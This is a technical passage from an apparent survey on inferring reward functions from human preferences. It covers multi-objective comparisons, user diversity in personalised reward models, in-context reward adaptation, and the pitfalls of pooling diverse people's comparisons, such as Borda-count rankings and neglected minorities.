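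Even with perfect data, the smallest number of features that explains people's behaviour may be lower than the true number. Suppose Ann has a neighbour whose reward is hers shifted by v = (0, 4). The two behave identically, so the simplest model uses one feature and gives them the same reward. Their true rewards require two features, but nothing either of them does in this environment could show it.

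### One person with several objectives

Features can also conflict within one person. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study an expert who compares two paths on several objectives, such as speed and safety. The expert can prefer either path, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better on some objective. Earlier methods usually discarded the "incomparable" answers.

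The model extends Bradley–Terry by giving each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If δ_1, …, δ_d are the differences between the two paths on the d objectives, the scores for preferring one path or the other are plus and minus half the sum of the δ's. The score for "equally good" is a constant. The score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of the δ's, which is the square root of their summed squared deviations from their mean.

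A single expert's answers are enough to determine the sum of the objectives if the analyst knows how many objectives there are and which basic features, such as visits to each square, they are built from. The comparisons must also include at least k(k + 1)/2 different feature differences for k features, or 325 for 25 features. The conflict between the objectives is harder to recover. Its scale remains unknown because an expert with mild conflicts who is very sensitive to them gives the same answers as a less sensitive expert with severe conflicts.

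With two objectives, the sum and the spread determine the two differences but not their order, so the only other ambiguity is which objective is which. With three or more, any rotation or reflection of all the objectives together that preserves the sum also preserves the spread, so the observer can't rule it out. For example, a path that is better by 3 on one objective and equal on the other two has differences (3, 0, 0), with a sum of 3 and a spread of √6. Differences of (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and spread, so the observer can't tell whether the path is at least as good on every objective or worse on one.

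Drago and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 25 squares with an artificial expert that made 5,000 comparisons between 20-step paths. They gave the learner the expert's true sensitivity to conflict. With two objectives, reaching a target square and reaching the top row, the learned rewards matched the true ones apart from a constant added to each objective. Every path has 20 steps, so such a constant changes all totals equally and comparisons can't reveal it. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two, and the top-row objective gave the target square a positive reward. The published maps are averages over ten runs, and each run could have found a different rotation, so a single run may look worse than the average.

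Errors in the learned objectives matter more for some uses than for others. A policy that is best for the sum of the learned objectives is also best for the sum of the true ones. With two objectives, any policy that is best under some weighting of the learned objectives is also best under some weighting of the true ones. With three objectives, Drago and colleagues can guarantee this only for weightings close to equal.

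A second expert could rule out the rotations, although Drago and colleagues don't consider this case. Suppose that two experts have the same three objectives but weight them differently, and that the observer knows how sensitive each expert is to conflict. The sum and the spread determine the sum of the squared differences, which is δ_1² + δ_2² + δ_3² for the first expert and w_1²δ_1² + w_2²δ_2² + w_3²δ_3² for the second, where the w's are the second expert's weights relative to the first's. By a standard result in linear algebra, if the three relative weights are positive and all different and the objectives are linearly independent, only one set of objectives fits both expressions, apart from their order. If the second expert weights the objectives the same way as the first, every rotation remains possible. In this case, a difference in goals makes each expert's objectives easier to infer,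 because the experts' answers reveal their conflict as well as their choices.

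## How varied users must be to learn a shared reward model

Developers of language models ask many people to compare responses, and those people want different things. One likes short answers and another likes warm ones, so a natural way to model them is to use the same features for everyone but weight them differently for each person. If the developer records who made each comparison, each user's comparisons are evidence about that user's reward.

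With enough comparisons, the developer could infer every reward this way without data from other users. Kang (2026) proves in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that if two models predict the same answers from a user, they also give that user the same rewards, apart from the usual constant for each prompt.

Data from other users can help infer each user's reward. Suppose the developer describes each response by 1,000 numbers, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them. Inferring the rewards of 500 users separately means estimating 1,000 weights for each user, or 500,000 weights. If everyone's reward is instead a weighted sum of the same five features, and each feature is a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers, the developer has to estimate only 5 · (1,000 + 500 − 5) = 7,475 numbers, about 15 per user. This reduction matters because hardly anyone will answer thousands of comparisons, though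 many people might answer fifty.

This saving depends on learning the right features, and users' answers reveal a feature only if somebody cares about it.

### Users whose weights lie on a line

Suppose responses vary in brevity and warmth, and three users have weights (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The users care to different degrees, but each gives the two features equal weight. Their rewards therefore depend only on the sum of brevity and warmth, and a model can't learn from their answers how much each feature contributes to that sum. It could add any quantity, such as the number of exclamation marks, to its measure of brevity, subtract it from its measure of warmth, and still predict all three users' answers perfectly.

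Kang uses a matrix to express how well a group of users covers the features. Writing w for a user's column of weights, the second-moment matrix is

G = average over users of w wᵀ.

If the learned features of a response differ from the true ones by a vector g, the users' average squared error in reward for that response is gᵀGg. (Each feature is measured relative to its average over a reference model's responses to the same prompt, which removes the constants.) For the three users, every entry of G is 14/3, so an error of (h, −h) gives gᵀGg = 0 for any h. If G has full rank, gᵀGg is zero only when g = 0, so any error in the features changes at least one user's reward and, with enough data, shows up in that user's answers.

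A fourth user with weights (1, 0) would give G full rank, but a thousand more users who weight brevity and warmth equally would not, even if they came from fifty countries. Kang makes the same point, that demographic variety counts only if it leads to variety in the weights. Weights that lie on a line keep G from having full rank only if the line passes through the origin. The weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a line that doesn't, so any two of these users are enough to separate the features.

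Yet the three original users care only about the sum of brevity and warmth, so they lose nothing when a model confuses the two. The full-rank test is therefore stricter than necessary for serving them well.

### Regret that stops growing

Kang measures success by regret. In each round, a user submits a prompt and the learner recommends the response with the highest estimated reward. Regret is how far this response falls short of the user's true favourite. A learner that keeps making mistakes keeps adding to its total regret, although often more and more slowly. Kang asks when the total stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds there are.

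The answer uses a weaker version of the full-rank condition that ignores harmless errors, which Kang calls decision-relevant user diversity. It applies to pairs of candidate models with almost the same weights but different features. A pair counts only if recommending responses according to one model, when the other is true, makes users worse off by at least some amount ε on average. For every such pair, the average of gᵀGg must stay above a fixed positive number as the weights get closer together. The three users on a line fail the full-rank condition but meet this one, because confusing brevity with warmth doesn't change any recommendation they receive.

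The theorem also assumes compactness and a reward gap. Compactness here means roughly that the parameters are bounded and that any limit of candidate models is also a candidate. Rewards must also change continuously with the parameters. The reward gap means that, in every candidate model, each user's favourite response has a higher reward than every other response by at least a fixed margin.

Under these assumptions and the diversity condition, a simple greedy learner has bounded regret. After each answer, it refits the features and weights to all the answers so far. It then samples new responses for comparison from the reference model, reweighted to favour those with a high estimated reward, and does nothing else to explore.

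The reward gap makes the bound possible. A model can't change gradually into one that recommends a different response without passing through a tie, and the gap rules out ties. The candidate models therefore fall into finitely many groups, each with its own recommendations. Using a model outside the true group lowers users' reward by at least a fixed amount, and such a model also predicts answers worse than the true model by at least some margin. Because the learner only tilts the reference model, it never stops showing any response, so evidence against the wrong models keeps accumulating. The chance that the best-fitting model is a wrong one then falls exponentially with the number of answers, so the expected number of mistaken rounds is finite.

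Kang's formula can still allow an enormous number of mistaken rounds. Suppose users compare two responses at a time, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the tilt multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its estimated reward before rescaling. Suppose also that every wrong model has an excess prediction loss of at least 0.01 per comparison, about what a model loses by predicting 57 per cent when the truth is 50. The formula then allows more than 40 billion mistaken rounds. Real learners will usually do far better, but the theorem doesn't show how much variety among users helps, because variety affects the bound only through the size of that excess loss.

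A similar result holds when a developer collects all the comparisons in advance, with responses drawn from the reference model. The number of answers needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only with log(1/ε), so each further tenfold reduction in regret takes the same number of additional answers.

The reward gap is a strong assumption for text because a language model can nearly always paraphrase the best response almost as well. Kang defends the assumption by noting that people often disagree about close comparisons, and suggests treating differences people can't perceive as no difference.

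### Can the condition fail?

Kang also proves that if the diversity condition fails, worst-case regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. This holds for any learner that keeps sampling responses at rates within a fixed factor of the reference model's. Kang therefore describes user diversity as both necessary and sufficient.

But the theorem's own assumptions guarantee that the diversity condition holds, however alike the users are. One result in the appendix shows that the condition is equivalent to requiring that every model that leaves users worse off by at least ε also predicts their answers worse than the true model by at least some fixed amount. A later lemma, which supports the result for data collected in advance, proves that this requirement is met using only compactness and the reward gap. Kang describes the requirement there as "not an additional diversity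 assumption". The paper doesn't combine the two results to draw this conclusion.

A proof by contradiction confirms this. If the condition failed, there would be a sequence of pairs of models whose rewards for users became arbitrarily close, while using the wrong model in each pair still caused users a loss of at least ε. By compactness, a subsequence of these pairs would converge to a pair of candidate models. These two models would give every user the same rewards and so recommend the same responses, so using the wrong one would cause no loss. But by continuity, it would still cause a loss of at least ε, which is a contradiction.

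Kang's proof that full rank suffices is almost the same. It uses full rank to show that errors in the features vanish, but the contradiction only requires the users' rewards to agree, which they do even without full rank.

The lower bound is therefore true but never applies. Its logarithm is also arbitrary. For a given number of rounds T, the proof uses two models so similar that the learner can't tell them apart for log T rounds. If the condition failed, the proof could just as well use two that stay indistinguishable for all T rounds, and regret would grow in proportion to T.

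The positive result still holds, and in a stronger form, since the greedy learner has bounded regret however little its users vary. This fits the observation that each labelled user's answers already determine their reward up to the constants. A developer who only wants to serve existing users, and can wait for enough answers from each, doesn't need them to be varied.

### Serving somebody new

Variety among earlier users matters when a new user arrives. If the developer has already learned the features from other people, only a few weights remain to be estimated, and a short series of comparisons may be enough. But if all earlier users weighted brevity and warmth equally, their comparisons don't separate the two features. The learned features may then be useless for a new user with weights (1, −1), who likes short answers and dislikes warm ones.

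Transfer learning, which uses data from old tasks to learn new ones faster, has a similar requirement called task diversity. Kang treats each user as a task and compares the full-rank condition to the version of task diversity in Du and colleagues (2021), which requires the old tasks to span every direction of the shared features that the new task needs.

The second-moment matrix also shows how much variety helps. If the developer knows the newcomer's weights w, the root-mean-square error in the newcomer's reward is at most √(wᵀG⁻¹w) times the root-mean-square error in the existing users' rewards, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The table gives this bound for the newcomer with weights (1, −1), assuming the existing users are split evenly between the two listed sets of weights.

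| Existing users' weights | Newcomer's largest possible error, as a multiple of theirs |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | No limit |
| (1, 1.1) and (1, 0.9) | 20 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1.4 |

The population in the second row has a full-rank matrix, but an average error of 0.05 in its rewards could become an error of 1 for the newcomer, so full rank is a weak guarantee when data are limited. A newcomer with weights (1, 1), however, would have an error no larger than the existing users' in that row. How varied the users must be therefore depends on who will arrive later, and a developer who expects unusual users has reason to recruit some of them early.

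### Adapting to a new person without retraining

A model can also learn to infer a new person's reward directly from a few of their comparisons. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a simple transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that receives these comparisons as part of its input. The features are known in advance, so the model only has to learn how to turn comparisons into weights.

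The model summarises a person by a vector μ, which is the average difference between the features of the responses they chose and those they rejected. It multiplies μ by a matrix learned from many other people. To show that the training data determine this matrix uniquely, Sun and colleagues assume that the second-moment matrix of μ over the population has full rank. This is the same kind of condition as Kang's, but it applies to a summary of each person's answers instead of their weights. If everyone in the training data had a μ on the same line through the origin, the data would not determine how to treat a new person whose μ lay off that line.

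Sun and colleagues prove that the model can remain wrong about some people even with a varied population and unlimited data. Suppose, for example, that the two responses always differ by one unit of a single feature, and everyone in the training data has a weight of 1 or −1. A person with a weight of 1 chooses the response with more of the feature 73 per cent of the time, which gives μ = 0.46. The model learns to multiply μ by 2.16 to recover the weight of 1. A newcomer with a weight of 3 chooses that response 95 per cent of the time, which gives μ = 0.91. Multiplying by 2.16 gives a weight of only 1.96, so the model predicts 88 per cent, even though its data on the newcomer show 95 per cent. Adding people with stronger preferences to the training data would change the multiplier, but no single multiplier can recover everyone's weight.

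Sun and colleagues blame the binary answers, and say that even expressive transformers cannot adapt to unseen people from such answers alone. Their proof covers only a single-layer model that applies a fixed linear rule to μ. They assume that differences between responses span all the features, which means that two people with different weights always have different values of μ. Ordinary logistic regression on a new person's answers would therefore recover their weights, given enough comparisons.

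Their remedy is to record how long each person takes to answer, which gives information about how strong the preference is. This could reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it isn't needed to identify the reward in the setting they describe.

### What the simulations test

Kang tested the bounded-regret theorem on artificial data with 10 users, 10 shared features, and 100 prompts and 100 responses per user. In each round, the learner compared a response sampled from its current policy with one chosen at random. Kang did one run of 400,000 rounds at each of three settings for how strongly the policy favoured responses with high estimated rewards.

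| Strength of tilt | Total regret after 200,000 rounds | Total regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with any regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Nearly all the regret came early, as the theorem predicts. But with a tilt of 1, the learner still made occasional mistakes near the end, and a single run can't show whether total regret had stopped growing or was still growing very slowly. Kang calls the experiment a qualitative check.

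All three runs used the same fully diverse set of users. Without a run in which users were too similar, the experiment can't show that variety made a difference.

It also can't show a benefit from sharing features. Prompts and responses each have five coordinates, and a user's reward puts a weight on each product of a prompt coordinate and a response coordinate, so describing it takes 25 numbers. Ten features can reproduce the rewards of any ten users exactly, if necessary by giving each user their own feature. The shared model therefore has 250 numbers to learn, the same as ten separate models.

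Kang checks the diversity of these users on the closest decisions, where a user's two best responses have similar rewards. The diagnostic measures how much the users vary, on average, in how strongly they would favour one of these responses over the other. The value was 17.46, which Kang takes as confirmation that the condition holds. But an average can be positive when users vary in only one direction. Users with weights (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would give a positive value whenever two responses differed in brevity alone. The smallest eigenvalue of G is a better test, because it gives the users' mean squared weight on the combination of features that they care about least. It was 3.05, so G had full rank, but 3.05 is tiny when the weights are on a scale of 100, as they were in this simulation.

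A second simulation comes closer to testing the effect of variety while holding the total amount of data fixed. Kang fitted models to as many as 100,000 answers collected in advance from 10, 50 or 100 users. The table shows what changed with the number of users. The third column shows how many numbers per user are needed to describe the features and weights.

| Users | Answers per user | Numbers to learn per user | Smallest eigenvalue of G |
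|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 13 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 11.5 | 22.8 |

In all three cases, regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of answers. Kang doesn't compare the rates, and a difference between them would be hard to interpret because each number of users had its own artificial problem. Adding users also changed the amount of data per person and the number of weights to learn, as well as the variety. A cleaner test would keep the number of users and answers the same and change only the directions of the weights. It would also measure errors for people who weren't in the training data, since they have the most to gain from variety.

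### Small groups and scarce data

Experiments with language models give some evidence that sharing features helps when a group supplies few answers. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) studies groups rather than individuals, and assumes that the developer knows which group gave each answer. It compares its method with MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024), which learns a separate reward for each group, then trains the language model to maximise the lowest group's reward.

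Learning a separate reward for each group is hard when one group is small. The standard bound on the error in a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the number of answers from that group. If a group supplies 5 per cent of the data, its bound is about 4.5 times as large as if it had supplied all of it. A method designed to help the worst-off group may then rely on a very inaccurate estimate of what its members want.

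Mukherjee and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews, with a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF produced worse responses for the minority as its share of the population fell. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when it made up about 20 per cent of the population.

Their own method replaces the separate rewards with shared features and a set of weights for each group. It learns the features from everybody's answers. They tested it on controlling the sentiment of text, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, with minorities of various sizes. It gave the minority better responses than MaxMin-RLHF did, especially when the minority was small, and improved the win rate (how often its responses won direct comparisons) by up to 20 per cent.

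These experiments vary how much data the minority supplies, not how varied the groups are. The majority's answers can help only with features that the majority also cares about. If the majority cared only about positivity and the minority only about brevity, the majority's answers would not help the model learn to measure brevity. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF when the groups have nothing in common. Sharing therefore works best when the minority cares about the same features as the majority but weights them differently.

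Kang's measure of regret can hide the second kind of minority because it is an average over users, weighted by how often they submit prompts. If one user in a hundred gets the wrong response every time, this adds only a hundredth of that user's loss to the average.

### Mixed results for personalised models

Several groups have built personalised reward models on this structure. LoRe (Bose et al., 2025) and reward factorisation (Shenfeld et al., 2025) learn a small number of features and a set of weights for each user. PAL (Chen et al., 2024) also describes users' different preferences with a small common structure. According to Kang, both Bose's and Shenfeld's groups reported better results than models without personalisation, but Rezk and colleagues (2025) found that models without personalisation often did as well or better, both in predicting people's answers and in the quality of the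 trained language models' responses.

Kang offers the diversity condition as an explanation for these conflicting findings, but a condition that always holds can't explain why a method works in one study and not in another. How much users disagree could still be part of the explanation, even when G has full rank.

Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 3, while half the users give warmth a weight of 0.3 and the other half −0.3. When one response is one unit more accurate and one unit warmer than another, people who like warmth choose it 96 per cent of the time and people who dislike warmth choose it 94 per cent of the time. A personalised model and a common one would therefore predict the same choice for everyone. The personalised model has an advantage only when the responses are about equally accurate. If they then differ by one unit of warmth, it can predict 57 per cent of choices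 correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a common model. Such a small advantage could easily disappear if each user's weights were estimated from a few dozen answers.

A small study of real comparisons also found little difference. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used a public dataset in which paid workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. They learned a vector of 16 numbers for each of 21 workers, grouped workers with similar vectors into two clusters, and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. On comparisons kept back for testing, the two models picked the preferred summary 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a single model for all 21 workers.

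All three results are barely better than guessing, so none of the models had learned much about anyone's preferences. Shashidhar and colleagues call their work preliminary. They don't report margins of error or the single model's results on each cluster, so the difference of about one percentage point may not reflect any benefit from clustering.

### Varied goals lead to more places

When people act in an environment instead of comparing responses, their different goals also take them to different states. *Exploration via Exploitation* (Woo, Joshi and Chi, 2026) shows that this can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. The paper studies a group of artificial agents, such as self-driving cars with different destinations in the same city, that share an environment but don't know its transition probabilities. The agents pool their records of which state followed which action, and each does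 whatever looks best for its own goal according to the shared estimates.

An agent acting alone in this way can get stuck, because it never tries an action that looks bad and so never discovers a mistake in its estimates. A varied group can avoid this. In one example, two agents start in the same state and can go up or down. One wants to reach state Y₁ and the other wants to reach Y₂. Even if they are wrong about which action leads where, the action that looks better to one looks worse to the other, so between them they try both.

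Woo and colleagues turn this into a condition on the whole group. The agents' choices must together reach every available combination of state and action with at least some minimum average probability, whatever transition probabilities the agents believe in. When this condition holds, the group's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes; otherwise, the agents may never find their best policies. A second method, which adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, works regardless of how similar the agents' goals are.

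Their simulations include the comparison missing from Kang's. They placed 64 agents in a random environment, first with identical rewards and then with independently drawn ones. The agents with identical rewards crowded into a few states, while those with different rewards spread out almost evenly. The number of agents was the same in both cases, so the difference came from their rewards.

Another experiment used groups of 1 to 128 agents over 1,500 episodes in eight random environments. Groups of one and four never met the coverage condition, and their regret per episode levelled off well above zero. Groups of 16 or more met it and did about as well as agents that explored deliberately, and groups of 128 did better.

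In this work, the agents know their own rewards from the start and learn only the transition probabilities. The result is still useful for inferring rewards, because the observer needs those probabilities too. Watching people with varied goals would give the observer data from more of the environment. But seeing a stranger cross a state that Ann never visits shows only where the actions there lead, not how much Ann would like being there, unless the two of them have features in common.

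## When answers from different people are pooled

The methods described so far depend on knowing which behaviour belongs to which person. Preference datasets often lack this information, and developers who have it often ignore it and fit a single reward to everyone's answers. In pooled data, the answers of people with different goals are averaged together, so more variety can increase the number of reward functions that fit the data.

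### Opposite tastes cancel out

Suppose half of a population ranks three options ABC, from best to worst, and the other half ranks them CBA. People then split 50–50 on every pair of options, as they would if the population were spread evenly over all six possible rankings. Pooled pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two populations, however many are collected, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of people in the second.

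Asking each person for their favourite of the three options distinguishes the two populations. Combined with the pairwise results, the favourites also show what share of people hold each ranking. For example, the share with the ranking CAB is the share who prefer A to B minus the share whose favourite is A. This stops working with four options, because the shares of the 24 rankings contain 23 independent numbers and people's favourites from every pair, every triple and the full set supply only 17.

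To learn more, the observer needs an assumption that connects people's answers about different options. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary across the population. They ask whether the observer can recover the distribution of weights from infinitely many people who each answer one question.

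If the question offers two options, the observer can't. When half the population has weights w and the other half has −w, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever w is. More generally, pooled comparisons depend only on how many more people hold a given set of weights than hold its exact opposite. Two opposed groups of equal size therefore look the same as a group that doesn't care. (This particular problem disappears if the analyst knows that everyone gives some feature, such as accuracy, a positive weight.)

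If the question offers three or more options, one answer per person is enough, and it only has to name the favourite. This follows from a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 for econometric models of demand. It requires the following conditions:

- The distribution of weights doesn't have very heavy tails. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The features of the options vary continuously in every direction around zero.
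- The options a person sees don't depend on that person's weights.

In a simple case, the extra information comes from how often people choose a middle option. Suppose three options have 1, 0 and −1 units of a feature, and half the population gives the feature a weight of w and the other half −w. People choose the middle option 33 per cent of the time if w is 0, 24 per cent if w is 1, and 5 per cent if w is 3, so its share of the choices shows how strong the opposing tastes are.

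Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied comparisons by the same person determine that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. They don't discuss people who answer exactly twice, but an original calculation suggests that two answers are enough to recover the distribution. Suppose half of people favour one option by 1 and the other half favour the other by 1. If each person answers the same comparison twice, independently, 61 per cent give the same answer both times. The figure rises to 91 per cent if the difference is 3, and is 50 per cent for people who don't care. Single answers determine the odd moments of the weights, such as the mean, and repeated answers determine the even ones, such as the mean square. Under the theorem's first two conditions, the moments determine the distribution. Naming a favourite among three options works for a similar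 reason, because it records two preferences of the same person.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three types of people, two of them exact opposites. Each person chose once, from either a pair or a triple of phrases describing a personality. An algorithm sorted the answers into groups and trained a language model for each group. For the two opposite types, the best of these models predicted 58 per cent of choices correctly after training on triples, and 52 and 55 per cent after training on pairs. For the third type, triples did slightly worse, with 63 per cent against 65. Models trained on large amounts of data with the true types known reached between 71 and 77 per cent, so the types weren't easy to learn even though they were identifiable in theory.

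### A small majority against a strong minority

A developer may not need to know the whole distribution of tastes, because the average reward of each option is enough to choose the best one on average. But pooled comparisons don't reveal those averages either.

Suppose 60 per cent of people favour A over B by 2, and 40 per cent favour B over A by 4. B's average reward is higher by 0.4 · 4 − 0.6 · 2 = 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group chooses A 88.1 per cent of the time, and the smaller group chooses it 1.8 per cent of the time. A therefore wins 0.6 · 88.1 + 0.4 · 1.8 = 53.6 per cent of all comparisons.

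In another population, everyone favours A by 0.14. A also wins 53.6 per cent of comparisons, but here A does have the higher average reward. Since the two populations produce the same pooled data, no method can rank the options correctly in both, however many people answer.

The averages differ because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Doubling a preference from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing the favourite only from 88 to 98 per cent, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. A model trained on their pooled answers learns to leave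 this information out, which helps most users a little but hurts the poorer ones a lot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the impossibility for people who never make mistakes, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to the Bradley–Terry model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved it for any choice model whose probabilities change continuously with rewards.

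These proofs concern options whose rewards have no known connection. If everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features, comparisons between very similar options can reveal the average reward, as another original calculation shows. Suppose A has one more unit of a feature than B, and people's weights on that feature are 2 for the larger group and −4 for the smaller. When two options differ by only a tenth of a unit, people choose the one with more of the feature 49.0 per cent of the time. The pooled data now correctly indicate that the average weight is negative, because small differences in reward shift choice probabilities almost proportionally. But it takes roughly 10,000 answers to tell 49 per cent from 50 reliably, and the method assumes that people respond to barely noticeable differences exactly as the model predicts.

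### What the standard method recovers

The standard method fits one Bradley–Terry reward to all the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and every pair of options compared equally often, this reward ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

If we ignore the small penalty on large rewards, the best fit makes each option's average predicted win rate equal to its actual one. In the Bradley–Terry model, an option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so the fitted rewards rank the options by their actual win rates.

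If everyone shares a reward, this order is also the order of that reward. If people differ, it can favour an option that nobody likes much. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge short, medium and long summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group's reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
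| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won against medium | 49.7% | – | 49.7% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they narrowly win against each of the others, so the fitted reward puts them first.

The ranking also depends on which options the developer includes. In another of their examples, two equally large groups have rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) for three responses. The second response has the highest average. It also ranks highest under the fitted reward if the third response makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common. If the third response's share rises to 4 per cent, the first response ranks above the second, although neither group likes the third response best. More data would not help, because the Borda count itself has changed.

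To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of Republicans, Democrats and others for the possible answers to 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306 questions, moving less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability between answers was enough to alter the ranking. Nobody in the surveys compared pairs of answers, so these figures depend on a model that turns each group's answers into rewards.

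Borda counts also give people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Someone who likes A best and fears that B will beat it can help A by ranking B last. Their answers then no longer show what they want, even if the developer models honest choices perfectly.

### Fitting one reward to several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a lower limit on the distance between a single fitted reward and a particular group's reward. This limit is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. A small group with unusual preferences therefore gets the worst fit.

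They tested this with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, changing the ratio between them in the training data. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
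| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the model did worse than chance for the minority. Yet its weighted accuracy was slightly higher than with equal groups, so a developer who tested it on a random sample of the same population might not notice the problem.

Their remedy requires data on which answers came from the same user, but not on which group the user belongs to. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each user to the model that best predicts all of that user's answers. It then refits the models and repeats. With 60 simulated users from two equally large groups, every user was in the right group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared language models' responses according to each group's preferences. A model trained to raise the lower of the two groups' rewards beat its starting model in 57.5 per cent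 of comparisons for one group and 60 per cent for the other. Training on a single reward learned from equally large groups gave 56 and 52 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts, so these differences are uncertain.

The lower limit reflects disagreement between people as well as lost information. Even a developer who knew everyone's reward exactly could not find a single reward that equalled two different ones. Keeping track of which user gave each answer lets the developer see this conflict but doesn't resolve it.

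### When people want nearly the same thing

Pooling is more reasonable when people differ only slightly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (2021), Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that each person's weights on a set of known features equal a common set of weights plus random deviations. Each person behaves optimally for their own weights, and the goal is to learn behaviour that does well under the common weights.

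The learner uses feature matching. It adds up the discounted features each teacher collects, averages these totals across teachers, and finds a policy that matches the average. Since reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with equal feature totals earn equal reward under any weights, including the common weights the learner doesn't know. The policy therefore does about as well as copying a teacher picked at random.

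The guarantee needs a lot of teachers but not much behaviour from each. With three features and a discount factor of 0.5, it takes about 320,000 teachers, observed for seven steps each, to come within 0.1 of the random teacher's total reward with 95 per cent confidence. (Features lie between −1 and 1 and the length of the vector of common weights is at most 1, so total reward can be at most about 3.5.)

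Copying a random teacher is a good policy if the teachers' rewards deviate only slightly from the common reward. Noothigattu and colleagues bound how much worse this policy is, on average, than the best policy for the common reward. In the worst case, the loss grows in proportion to the number of features. It persists even with infinitely many teachers, because many of them behave suboptimally under the common reward.

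No method can always do better. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a decision between three actions. One scores moderately on two features, and each of the others scores well on one feature and badly on the other. The common reward values both features equally, so the moderate action is best. Personal deviations from this reward push many teachers towards the extreme actions, and the scores can be set so that each action attracts exactly a third of the teachers. They then add two more features and find a different common reward that also produces equal thirds but makes another action best. Even an observer who knew every teacher's policy could not tell which common reward was true.

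In other cases, the deviations help, because without them the teachers' behaviour would reveal only which action is best. If the deviations follow a known normal distribution, the popularity of each action also shows how good it is, much as hidden shocks make a soft-optimal person's choices more informative. For decisions without later consequences, Noothigattu and colleagues give a method that finds the best action whenever the data determine it, if the features of the actions are sufficiently independent. In simulations with 500 teachers, the method found the best action even when very few teachers chose that action, whereas picking the most popular action failed.

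The feature-matching guarantee doesn't require like-minded teachers. Suppose the people in the 60–40 example each choose their favourite. A policy that matches them chooses A 60 per cent of the time, which loses 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24 in average reward compared with always choosing B. A policy that maximises the pooled Bradley–Terry reward always chooses A and loses 0.4. But a guarantee of doing as well as a random person isn't very useful when people want very different things.

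Some methods for pooled comparisons assume that people share the same preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2024) treats disagreement as inconsistency and smooths the learned reward to keep contradictory answers from destabilising it. Yet much of the disagreement about language models' responses isn't error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several annotators per comparison and found diverging preferences in 39 per cent of comparisons in one and 24 per cent in the other. More than three quarters of the disagreements they examined involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Standard reward models still predicted clear winners when preferences diverged, much as they did when annotators agreed. Pooling does little harm if people's tastes differ only slightly from a common average, but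 the pooled data alone can't confirm that they do.

### Asking the same person again

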